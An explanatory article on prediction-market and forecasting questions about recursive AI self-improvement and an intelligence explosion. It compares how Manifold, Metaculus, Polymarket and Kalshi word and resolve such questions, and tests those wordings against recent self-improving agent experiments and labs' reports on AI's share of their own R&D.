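# Prediction market questions on recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

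## How forecasting questions work and what these ones ask

Forecasting platforms are websites where people put probabilities on future events and later find out how accurate they were. The best known are Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. On Manifold and Metaculus, users ask about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI in repeated rounds, each making the next more productive. They also ask about an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI capability that this process might cause.

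One example is Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?* On 7 February 2026 it had 190 traders and a price of 16%. The question was still open, even though OpenAI had released GPT-5 the previous August and anyone could try it.

The title of the GPT-5 question leaves out nearly everything a judge would need to decide the answer. The question's *creator* (the user who wrote it, here NathanHelmBurger) therefore added *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether a question ends YES or NO. Under these criteria, the improvement can happen outside the model's own weights, in code and memory systems wrapped around it. The system doesn't have to produce new science and can build in methods that already exist. But there must be several steps, and later versions must be better than earlier ones at making further improvements. Gains that soon level off don't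 count, and the creator gave the example of GPT-4 with Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises its own attempts and tries again.

The criteria also limit how much computing power the improvement can use, which a reader couldn't guess from the title. In the comments on Manifold, a trader asked how much was allowed and suggested 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the compute used to train GPT-5. The creator chose 3%, reasoning that anything larger would be implausible to measure, and added it to the criteria. If GPT-5 could improve itself only by using 10% of its training compute, the question would resolve NO. Another trader asked whether humans have recursive self-improvement in the question's sense, and the creator answered that they won't until they can substantially alter their own brains.

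### From a bet to a percentage

On Manifold, a trader buys shares in YES or NO. According to its FAQ, Manifold pays Ṁ1 for each share in the correct outcome and nothing for the others (Ṁ stands for mana, the site's play money). If a YES share costs Ṁ0.16 and a trader puts the chance at 25%, the share is worth Ṁ0.25 on average by the trader's estimate, so the trader expects to gain Ṁ0.09 by buying it. A trader who puts the chance at 5% does better with a NO share, which costs Ṁ0.84 and is worth Ṁ0.95 on average by that estimate. A trader who puts the probability at *p* when a YES share costs *c* expects to gain *p* − *c* on a YES share and *c* − *p* on a NO share. Buyers of YES push the price up and buyers of NO push it down. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* notes that a person wants neither to buy nor to sell only when the price matches their own probability.

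People therefore often read a price of Ṁ0.16 as a 16% probability. This is more reliable in a busy market, because a single large bet can move the price a long way in a quiet one. Some of these markets are very quiet. Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* had 15 traders in October 2025, when it stood at 78%.

Polymarket works the same way, with real money. One dollar creates one Yes share and one No share, and the winning share is worth $1 when the question resolves, so the two prices should add up to about $1.

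Forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of trading, so it is not a market. They can change their forecasts until the question closes. The site takes the latest forecast from each person, gives newer ones more weight and publishes the median. Once the outcome is known, each person receives two scores, one against an impartial baseline and one against the other forecasters. The site's FAQ has an example of a five-day question that resolves Yes. Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. Their Peer scores, which compare them with one another, are +96 for Alex, +10 for Bailey and −106 for Cedar. The published forecast falls from 70% to 60% when Cedar joins and to 50% when Bailey leaves, although none of the three has changed their mind.

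Metaculus forecasters answer "when" questions by drawing a probability curve over a range of dates. People who create questions on Manifold usually list deadlines instead ("before 2030", "before 2035"), each with its own price.

The sites also differ in who writes the questions and who acts as the *resolver*, the person or body that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. Kalshi, a real-money exchange, resolves its own questions, as its *Market Outcomes* explains.

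| Site | Stake | Who writes the questions | Who resolves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Play money that nobody can convert to cash | Any user | The creator; moderators overturn the result in exceptional cases |
| Metaculus | Scores, plus cash prizes in tournaments | Staff, or users whose proposals moderators select and edit | Metaculus administrators; for a few important questions, a named individual or council |
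| Polymarket | A digital token worth a dollar | The company | Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750; after two disputes, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote |
| Kalshi | Dollars | The company | Kalshi, using the source named in the contract |

The table gives the procedure on Polymarket's international site. On its US site the company's own markets team decides, according to the Polymarket Guide.

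Which questions exist depends a lot on who can write them. Manifold is the only trading site that lets users create markets (Asterisk, 2026). That may be starting to change, since in November 2026 Kalshi posted documentation for markets on concerts and weather that users could request (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*). So far, though, the companies have mostly offered what bettors come for. By Asterisk's count, sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Their questions about advanced AI tend to be about public announcements. The Information described bets on Kalshi and Polymarket about whether OpenAI would *announce* artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as smart as a person. Manifold's traders were betting on when AGI would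 arrive.

Every forecasting site needs a way to close a question that nobody can decide. On Manifold, only moderators and staff can resolve a question as N/A, which cancels it and returns everyone's mana. Traders who had already sold at a profit have to give the profit back. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or Annulled if the facts are clear but the wording is not, and doesn't score it in either case.

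### What the words mean

The argument behind these questions dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, this machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one again, and the result would be an intelligence explosion. Good's argument concerns feedback in technological development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres could form the loop together, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. A growing share of AI labour in research doesn't by itself prove that such a loop exists.

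A self-improvement loop doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points on some scale of capability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before because the easiest improvements are made first. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never passes 20. (For a first gain *g* and a ratio *r* below 1 between successive gains, the limit is *g*/(1 − *r*).) If each round adds at least as much as the last, there is no ceiling, and if the rounds also get shorter, the rise is fast. Since an AI could improve itself recursively and still level off, a forecaster can, without contradiction, put a high probability on recursive self-improvement and a low one on an intelligence explosion.

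The term has also become looser since Good's day. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who checks the improvement. Systems at the weak end draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. The model itself stays the same, and the benefit disappears when the session ends. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Systems at the strong end do AI research, proposing hypotheses and running experiments, and might one day improve how people build AI. Only 139 of the papers are about systems of this kind.

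Chen and colleagues' most important distinction is between *bounded self-refinement*, where a fixed outside standard defines what counts as better, and *open-ended* recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes that standard or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers they survey are about the bounded kind, usually with a person auditing the results. The survey can cover work inside the leading AI companies only if they publish it. This matters a good deal for forecasting, because the most advanced self-improvement loops would be in those companies.

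The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In his weak form, a system improves within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In his strong form, it gets better at improving itself, which no deployed system has convincingly done, according to the paper. The GPT-5 question requires the strong form because later steps must be better at making further improvements, though a small demonstration would be enough.

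Other definitions of recursive self-improvement are much easier to meet. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and continue with the revised version. Coding agents that edit their own tools and instructions already do this. The programmer Willison (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping to train their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* instead uses it to mean a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company says "We are not there yet", even though its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. At about the same time, OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. A question that asked only whether recursive self-improvement had begun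 by the end of 2026 could therefore defensibly resolve yes or no.

### The event and the resolution

A price estimates the chance that the question will resolve YES, which can differ from the chance that the event in the title will happen. This difference explains much of what is puzzling about these prices. Manifold's FAQ mixes the two, describing a price in one place as the probability that the underlying event will happen and in another as the chance that the market will resolve YES. Polymarket is more careful, and warns traders that the title describes the question but the rules define how it resolves.

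A question may not resolve YES even if the event it is about happens. OpenAI might set up a self-improvement loop without disclosing it; the creator of the GPT-5 question expected that the public wouldn't know at first. Or the loop might work but use too much compute to qualify. A question can also resolve YES when the event hasn't happened. Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* has "Self-Improving AI" in brackets in its title, but its criteria only compare an AI with the average human researcher who works without AI, so an AI could meet them without ever improving itself or any other system.

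Two versions of one question can get very different probabilities. In a separate post, *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, the creator of Manifold's GPT-5 question was about 95% confident that the process would work for at least a few rounds, given more engineering and more compute than the Manifold question permits. The creator deliberately made the Manifold version harder so that the bet would be more balanced, and traders had it at 14% in April 2025. The gap must come partly from the stricter test and partly from disagreement about GPT-5, but nobody can tell from the price how much comes from each.

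A forecasting question can fail because of its condition, resolver, evidence or payout. Questions unrelated to AI have already had problems with the first three. Metaculus once asked when a fusion reactor would reach ignition without defining "ignition", which researchers use differently depending on the type of reactor and which energy they count. The question went unscored. Questions about recursive self-improvement could easily have the same problem, since it is also supposed to become self-sustaining at some point.

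Two resolvers can also disagree about the same event. At the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone in another artist's halftime show. Traders had put more than $47 million into Kalshi's market on the halftime performers and over $10 million into a similar one on Polymarket. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi read its own terms more conservatively, as the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes. On Manifold, one person usually interprets the terms, and that person may own shares in the answer.

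Even when a question's condition is clear, the evidence needed to resolve it can be missing. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. Its administrators thought they probably had, but found no clear proof and resolved the question as Ambiguous. Another question, about the price of ransomware kits, relied on an annual Microsoft report, but Microsoft left the figure out that year. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* similarly depends on what OpenAI reports about its own models.

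A trader who bought YES on the intelligence explosion question at 78% paid Ṁ78 for every Ṁ100 they would receive if it resolved YES. They may have to wait until 2035 for the payout, and they will get it only if the website is still running after the explosion.

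## Questions that test for a self-improvement loop

Three Manifold questions describe a self-improvement loop in enough detail that someone could, in principle, check for one. One is the GPT-5 question. *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, by Nicholas Zinner, requires a gain of at least 5% from each cycle. *Before 2028, will there be a major self-improving AI policy?*, by the user tailcalled, is about an AI that keeps learning from the results of its own actions.

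All three require improvement that repeats, but only the GPT-5 question also requires the system to become better at improving. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the word *improver* for whatever proposes, tests and applies the changes. A fixed improver can produce better and better agents without getting better at improving them. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets the stronger requirement that each successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

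Suppose every round adds 5 points to a score. If each round takes 100 hours of computing, the system is improving at a steady rate. If the rounds take 100, 80 and 64 hours, it is getting better at improving. Calendar time can mislead because adding machines also shortens the rounds. If the rounds need 100, 150 and 225 hours of computing but the company doubles its machines after each one, they finish in 100, 75 and about 56 hours. Progress speeds up even though each improvement takes more work than the last, a possibility Sunehag also points out.

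The questions also differ on what the "self" is and how much people may help it.

| | GPT-5 question | Zinner's question | tailcalled's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "self" | GPT-5 with the code and memory around it | "A single AI system" | The model that chooses the actions |
| Human help | Minimal prompting and surrounding code | None between cycles | None in learning from its actions; any amount in improving how it learns |
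| Required gain | Several clear steps, with later steps better at improving | At least 5% on a benchmark, three times in a row | No set amount |
| What an outsider can check | A public demonstration, but probably not its share of training compute | Benchmark scores, if somebody kept each version | Very little without access to the company's training process |

### The GPT-5 question

The GPT-5 question begins with the condition that GPT-5 must beat GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 beat GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI compared the two steps and found dramatic benchmark gains in both, but cautioned that no single objective measure exists. The criteria don't cover a GPT-5 that falls short, so the resolver would have to choose between NO and N/A.

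GPT-5 must also succeed with "a minimal amount of prompt engineering / scaffolding". Scaffolding is the code that feeds a model prompts and runs what it writes. *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, a separate post by the question's creator, describes a much more elaborate process. It would run prompts over every relevant paper and code repository, write code from what it found, test the ideas on toy models and move the promising ones up to larger models. People would do much of the early work, at a cost of millions of dollars. A short script would presumably meet the Manifold question's requirement and this process would not, but the creator gave no measure of "minimal", so the limit could be anywhere in between.

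The creator also guessed that about 0.1% of the model's suggestions would work, and thought this was enough if the system could test millions of them. A commenter objected that with so few good ideas, even slightly unreliable tests would let through mostly bad ones. The arithmetic supports this. If 1,000 of a million suggestions are good, a test that passes all of those and wrongly passes 1% of the rest also lets through 9,990 bad ones, so about 91% of the apparent improvements are false. A second, independent test of the same quality would cut the bad ones to about 100, but more testing uses more compute, and the question's limit is 3% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

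Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute was used to train GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts it below GPT-4.5 but treats the exact numbers as uncertain. It is also unclear what to include. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and the total would be higher if it included the experiments that led up to that run or the compute for any larger model that generated training data for GPT-5.

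Traders on Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* disagreed widely in 2025, before the model's release. They put 28% on 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute), 31% on the next range, up to 1.4 × 10²⁷, and 22% on the one after that, up to 4 × 10²⁷. If OpenAI publishes no figure, that question uses the first credible estimate in a public database, but the self-improvement question has no such fallback. A loop that uses 10²⁵ FLOP would be within the 3% limit only if training GPT-5 took more than about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well inside the traders' first range.

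A demonstration that used much less compute would avoid the problem. In the comments on Manifold, the creator expected the first signs to appear at less than 0.1% of the training compute. A loop that used 4 × 10²³ FLOP would be under 3% even if GPT-5's training had taken only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and traders thought it very unlikely to have taken less. But by the end of 2023, the creator thought that a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 50% to 100% of the original training compute. That would exceed the limit, so only early signs of a loop could resolve the question YES.

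The creator also said in the comments that not leveling off means the trend must "seem at least linear (not slowing)" for as long as anyone can observe it, though individual steps can be small. This is weaker than the written criteria. Scores of 40, 42, 44 and 46 at equal cost lie on a straight line, but they don't by themselves show that the later versions are better improvers. They would if the later points were harder to gain, because only a better improver could keep up the pace. A resolver could therefore accept a straight line under the comment but reject it under the criteria.

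Traders seem to have learned little from the release of GPT-5. The price was 15% in November 2024 and 16% in February 2026, six months after the model came out. The creator had suggested three ways the public might learn the answer: an improvement dramatic enough to be obvious from outside, an announcement by OpenAI, or a test by ARC, a group that evaluated models. The creator accepted that the question might have to resolve N/A if none of these happened.

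### Three gains of 5%

Zinner's question applies to any AI system. The system must identify changes to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (how a trained model produces answers), make them, and gain at least 5% on a "standardized benchmark". It must do this three times in a row with no human intervention between cycles, and an independent party must verify the result. The criteria don't specify the benchmark or the verifier.

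On 25 March 2026 the question had two traders. Their prices implied a 12% chance before October 2026, 50% before December 2029 and 89% before December 2035. The price for December 2030 was also 50%, which would mean no chance in the year after December 2029. In a market this small, it is more likely that the traders neglected to adjust the price than that they believed this. Zinner's description gives a much earlier forecast, July 2027, from the website Future Shock.

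The 5% could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If it is relative, a score *s* becomes 1.05*s* after one cycle and 1.05³*s* = 1.158*s* after three, a total rise of 15.8%. On a benchmark with a maximum of 100%, the starting score can't be above 100 ÷ 1.1576, or about 86.4%. If the 5% means percentage points, three cycles add 15 points and the starting score can't be above 85%. These limits are close, but a system that starts low needs far fewer points if the gain is relative.

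| Starting score | Score needed after three relative gains of 5% | Score needed after three gains of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 25% |
| 40% | 46.3% | 55% |
| 60% | 69.5% | 75% |
| 85.6% | 99.1% | Impossible |

The last two rows come from ELITE, a real system in which a coding agent edits its own software in a loop. The loop raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That rise is large enough for seven relative gains of 5%, or five gains of 5 points. An agent that began at 85.6% would need a nearly perfect score to qualify with relative gains and couldn't qualify with gains in points. The rule is therefore hardest for the best systems to meet, unless the resolver accepts a new benchmark or one without a maximum, such as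 program speed.

At the low end, a relative gain can be due to luck. An agent that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly needs only one more correct answer for a relative gain of 5%. The standard error of that score is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so an unchanged agent could easily gain one point just by retaking the test.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a cycle. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE's procedure. In each generation, the agent proposes several changes and builds a version of itself with each. The versions that pass a check supply material for one combined change, which must pass a second check. If nothing passes, the old agent continues unchanged. The loop uses no task scores. To apply Zinner's rule, a verifier would have to save every generation, test it later and decide whether a generation with no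 change breaks the run of three.

The rule doesn't require acceleration. An agent that goes steadily from 40% to 42%, 44.1% and 46.3%, taking a month for each step, qualifies. So does an agent whose gains shrink from 12% to 8% to 5% and then stop, which is the pattern the GPT-5 question excludes. An agent whose gains grow from 2% to 4% to 8% fails because the first two are too small.

The strictest part of the wording is its ban on "improvement menus", which means the system must work out for itself what type of change to make. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Tang (2026) ran two cycles with the language model Qwen3.6-27B. In each, the model searched for better ways to divide a task among copies of itself and then trained on records of that work. Its performance per output token (a word or part of a word) rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Spread evenly over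 two cycles, even the lower figure is a gain of about 9.5% per cycle, though the gain is in efficiency, not in a plain benchmark score. But Tang's method fixes both types of change in advance, so a third cycle wouldn't have satisfied Zinner's question.

### Learning without recursion

In tailcalled's question, "policy" is a machine learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. A language model is a policy because it gives the probability of each possible next word. The criteria require a major AI system with such a policy to record at least some of what happens after it acts, work out what it could have done better and continually update itself accordingly, all without people or another AI. The system does not have to improve its own ability to learn, because people are allowed to do that.

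The creator's example is an AI that maintains a company's software. It writes and deploys some code, and the system crashes. The AI investigates, works out how it could have prevented the crash, and changes its own policy so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

A trader called vluzko still couldn't tell what the "aftermath" of an action meant, and argued that existing chatbots might already meet this condition because companies were training them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly, and vluzko counted the ratings as an aftermath. The creator disagreed, because they knew of no language model that had run code on a live server during training and been graded on real users' complaints.

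That objection is probably weaker now. Sunehag cites a February 2026 report by the data company Scale AI that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved reinforcement-learning environments, where a model acts and learns from the results. People and other programs usually control this training, and it usually happens before the model is released, so the requirement that the AI continually update itself is now the harder one to meet.

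The creator also ruled out actor-critic systems, in which one part chooses actions and another scores them. When vluzko asked about a single network that does both, the creator conceded that the exclusion came from an intuition that the four written conditions didn't capture. The creator meant an AI with a more "unified" mind. If it could reason step by step about its tasks, it should be able to reason the same way about improving itself.

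Any gain is enough, however small, but an outsider would struggle to confirm it. Users might notice that a product had changed overnight without knowing whether the model had updated itself or engineers had updated it. The market price was 78% in April 2025, with 12 traders, and 74% in March 2026.

### Trying the wordings on real systems

In July 2026 the startup Weco published AIDE², in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another's code. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* by the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026). Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that the loop ran unattended and produced seven successively better versions, and that the gains extended to unfamiliar tasks.

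Whether the seven unattended improvements count for Zinner's question depends on what the "single AI system" includes, though the number seems more than sufficient. If the system is the pair of agents, it rewrote part of itself, but if it is only the agent that did the rewriting, it improved a different agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" in self-improvement as purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself. By that standard, the improved agent would have to take over some of the rewriting.

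People also set AIDE²'s goals, tests and budget. Zinner's wording permits this because it bars human intervention only between cycles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a claim of autonomous self-improvement has to specify how much humans are involved and where, but Zinner's criteria do not specify either for the setup. AIDE² would still need a 5% gain in each of three consecutive steps, confirmed by someone independent of Weco.

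AIDE² would fail the GPT-5 question's main test, whichever model it used. The rewritten agent is better at research tasks, but nobody has shown that it is better at rewriting agents. Weco claims only the first of three levels of self-improvement.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the paper on AIDE², explains that every version had the same evaluation budget, so that a higher score would reflect a better method and not more computing. Zinner's criteria for the Manifold questions are less strict because they don't require equal budgets. An agent could change its inference pipeline to answer every question ten times and submit the most common answer, and if its score rose by 5%, that would count as a successful cycle.

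*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what the GPT-5 question describes, because it let the improver edit itself. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. It begins with little more than a language model, a command line and a tool for editing files. The system tests each new version and keeps it in an archive, from which it chooses the parents of later versions.

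The researchers then tested whether later meta agents were better at improving task agents. They froze a meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent, and measured the gain on the new job of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0 on a scale that runs to 1. Hyperagents that had evolved on two other jobs, judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, gained 0.630. When the researchers paired only the evolved meta agent with the original task agent, the gain was still 0.620. Part of the gain was easy to achieve, because the original task agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Even so, the evolved meta agents could make improvements that the original could not, as the GPT-5 question requires.

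The evidence on whether improvement levels off is less favourable. Given 200 attempts and allowed to keep editing themselves, the evolved hyperagents reached only 0.640. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference is not statistically significant. The grading test may simply leave little room for improvement, since a specialised program written by people scored 0.670. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, found that existing studies had not reliably established it. If the hyperagents had run on GPT-5, the question's creator would have had good evidence that later versions were better at making improvements, but also reason to doubt that they would keep getting better.

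In the same experiments, the answer to Zinner's question depends on how the resolver defines a cycle and a 5% gain. Over 80 rounds of rewriting, the hyperagents' median score on a full set of programming tasks rose from 0.084 to 0.267. If each round counts as a cycle, three consecutive rounds must each bring a 5% gain. The test is much easier to pass if the 80 rounds are divided into three long cycles, because the score more than tripled overall. In another run, a hyperagent raised the accuracy of the specialised grading program from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. That is a relative gain of 7.1% but a gain of only 4 percentage points, so it is large enough only if the 5% is relative. Outsiders could at least check these results, because the researchers published their code and logs.

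Neither system meets tailcalled's criteria. Both are research experiments, whereas the question requires a major AI system that keeps learning from its own actions.

Another Manifold question, *Will AI be Recursively Self Improving by mid 2026?*, stood at 10% on 25 March 2026. Its title doesn't specify a test, so the answer depends on the definition. Under Anthropic's definition, which requires full autonomy, the answer is probably NO. The "early signs" that OpenAI reported, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, could support a YES, and so could the hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues first described in March. AIDE² came out in July, probably just too late to count. tailcalled's question stood at 74% the same day, but it didn't require recursion and had another year and a half to run.

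## Questions that test whether AI builds its successor

Some questions test only whether an AI has built the next AI, without requiring the process to repeat. "Built" is hard to judge because people and AI already build new models together. Computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

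A resolver therefore needs a rule for dividing the credit. Suppose a researcher has an idea for a new training method, an AI writes the code, and the method would not exist without both. If a contributor's credit is whatever would be lost without them, each gets 100% and the total is 200%. An even split gives each 50%, but the result would be the same if the AI had the idea and the researcher wrote the code. The question's wording has to specify the rule, and it can do so in at least four ways.

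| Rule | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| No human takes part | A log of every decision, from the plan for the new model to its final tests, with the name of whoever made it |
| AI does a stated share of the work | A list of tasks, a weight for each, and a grade for how much of it AI did |
| AI outperforms human researchers | A trial in which both work on the same problems with the same computing budget, and the judges don't know whose work they are reading |
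| The AI-built model beats the human-built one | Two models trained with equal compute, one by AI and one by people, and scored on tests new to both |

These rules can give opposite answers. An AI that trains a successor on its own satisfies the no-human rule even if the successor is worse. If people direct thousands of agents and produce the best model yet, that may satisfy the share rule, but it fails the no-human rule.

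### No human takes part

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI R&D without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and at 60% or more by the end of 2028. The blogger hashcollision, in *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, quotes Clark as describing a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the forecast as a 60% chance of a model "fully training its successor". Clark's quoted wording requires only that an AI be able to build its successor, while Axios' wording requires that one actually do so, and a company could have an AI with the ability but never let it try.

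AI labs might realistically keep humans involved in building new models even after AI could do it alone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Even if OpenAI met that target, a question that requires no human involvement could still resolve NO at the end of the year. If the question asked about ability instead, the resolver would have to guess the result of an experiment that nobody had run. A reader of hashcollision's essay raised this problem, asking how anyone would tell whether one Claude model could create the next when Anthropic is obviously not going to try it.

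Even a complete log wouldn't settle every dispute about whether an AI built its successor, because people still set the goal, approve the budget and buy the chips. Zinner's question about three improvement cycles avoids this difficulty by barring human involvement only between cycles. A question about successors could similarly count only human involvement after the AI receives its instructions. Without a starting point, a trader holding NO shares could always point to a human somewhere in the process.

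hashcollision puts the chance of self-improvement without humans by the end of 2028 below 10%. The essay accepts that AI is automating much of the engineering, such as debugging, fine-tuning and rerunning published experiments. But it argues that doing many parts of the job doesn't imply being able to do the whole job. Whoever builds a leading model also has to choose research directions, divide scarce compute among projects, repair failed training runs and interpret ambiguous results.

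Errors also add up over a long project. If 50 steps all have to go right and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Having other agents check the work would raise that figure, provided they didn't make the same mistakes.

Partial automation can make research much faster and still leave people essential. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest one step at a time at their old speed, the project runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast as before. That is 5 times at 80% and 20 times at 95%. The remaining human work limits the speedup, which is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The tasks left to people are also likely to be the hardest to automate.

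Some of hashcollision's evidence will soon be out of date. The essay relies partly on benchmarks that models were failing when it was published, and the share of Anthropic's R&D that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. Such rapid growth weakens arguments based on what AI can't do yet. It doesn't refute the argument about the whole job, because a rising share doesn't show that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Part of the gap between 60% and 10% may also come from wording, since hashcollision's forecast is for end-to-end recursive self-improvement and Clark's is for a system that could plausibly build one successor.

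According to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports, neither company's AI met the no-human rule as of August 2026. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### AI does a stated share of the work

A question that resolves on the share of AI R&D done by AI allows for some human involvement, but it has to specify a unit and a threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D. A question with that definition and no threshold would resolve YES today. If the threshold were one half, the answer would depend on which unit the resolver counts.

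| What the resolver counts | Figure | Over half? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Yes |
| Agents' share of all working time in OpenAI's research organisation, mid-August 2026 | About 76% | Yes |
| Anthropic's R&D in which Claude at least "collaborates", August 2026 | Over 90% | Yes |
| Anthropic's R&D that Claude "leads", August 2026 | About 26% | No |
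| Anthropic's R&D that Claude does fully autonomously, August 2026 | None | No |

The code figure is the easiest to collect and probably the least informative, because AI can write most of the code without people writing any less. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineers' entire earlier quarterly output.

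The 76% comes from OpenAI's report that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (3.1 ÷ 4.1 is about 0.76). OpenAI counts every eight hours of agent running time as a workday, so the ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds more to the total than one that solves the problem in ten minutes. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described the ratio as more than three days of research *output* per human day, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

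According to OpenAI's other figures, the agents still needed direction from people. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring who does the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a measure of how far AI is building the next version of itself, as opposed to people building it. The grades come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 on how much AI automates it:

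- **0, not used:** AI adds nothing.
- **1, marginal:** AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people do the work.
- **2, assists:** AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates:** AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- **4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
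- **5, autonomous:** AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. An outsider using these grades to resolve a question would therefore rely on one AI's judgement of how much work another had done.

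The grades don't determine a single figure for AI's share of the work. If over 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, about 64% or more is at level 3. A resolver might give AI four-fifths of the credit for level 4 work and three-fifths for level 3 work. AI's share would be at least 59% (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.6), and a question with a threshold of one half would resolve YES. A resolver who counted only the work that Claude led would put the share at 26% and answer NO.

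Even level 5 on every task wouldn't quite satisfy the no-human rule, because that level allows "little" human involvement. An AI also might not need to reach level 5 on every task to build a successor. Epoch AI notes that AIs may not need to write summary memos for one another, and that they might make progress in ways unlike human research. A list of what people do now could miss that work.

### Crediting AI with the speed of progress

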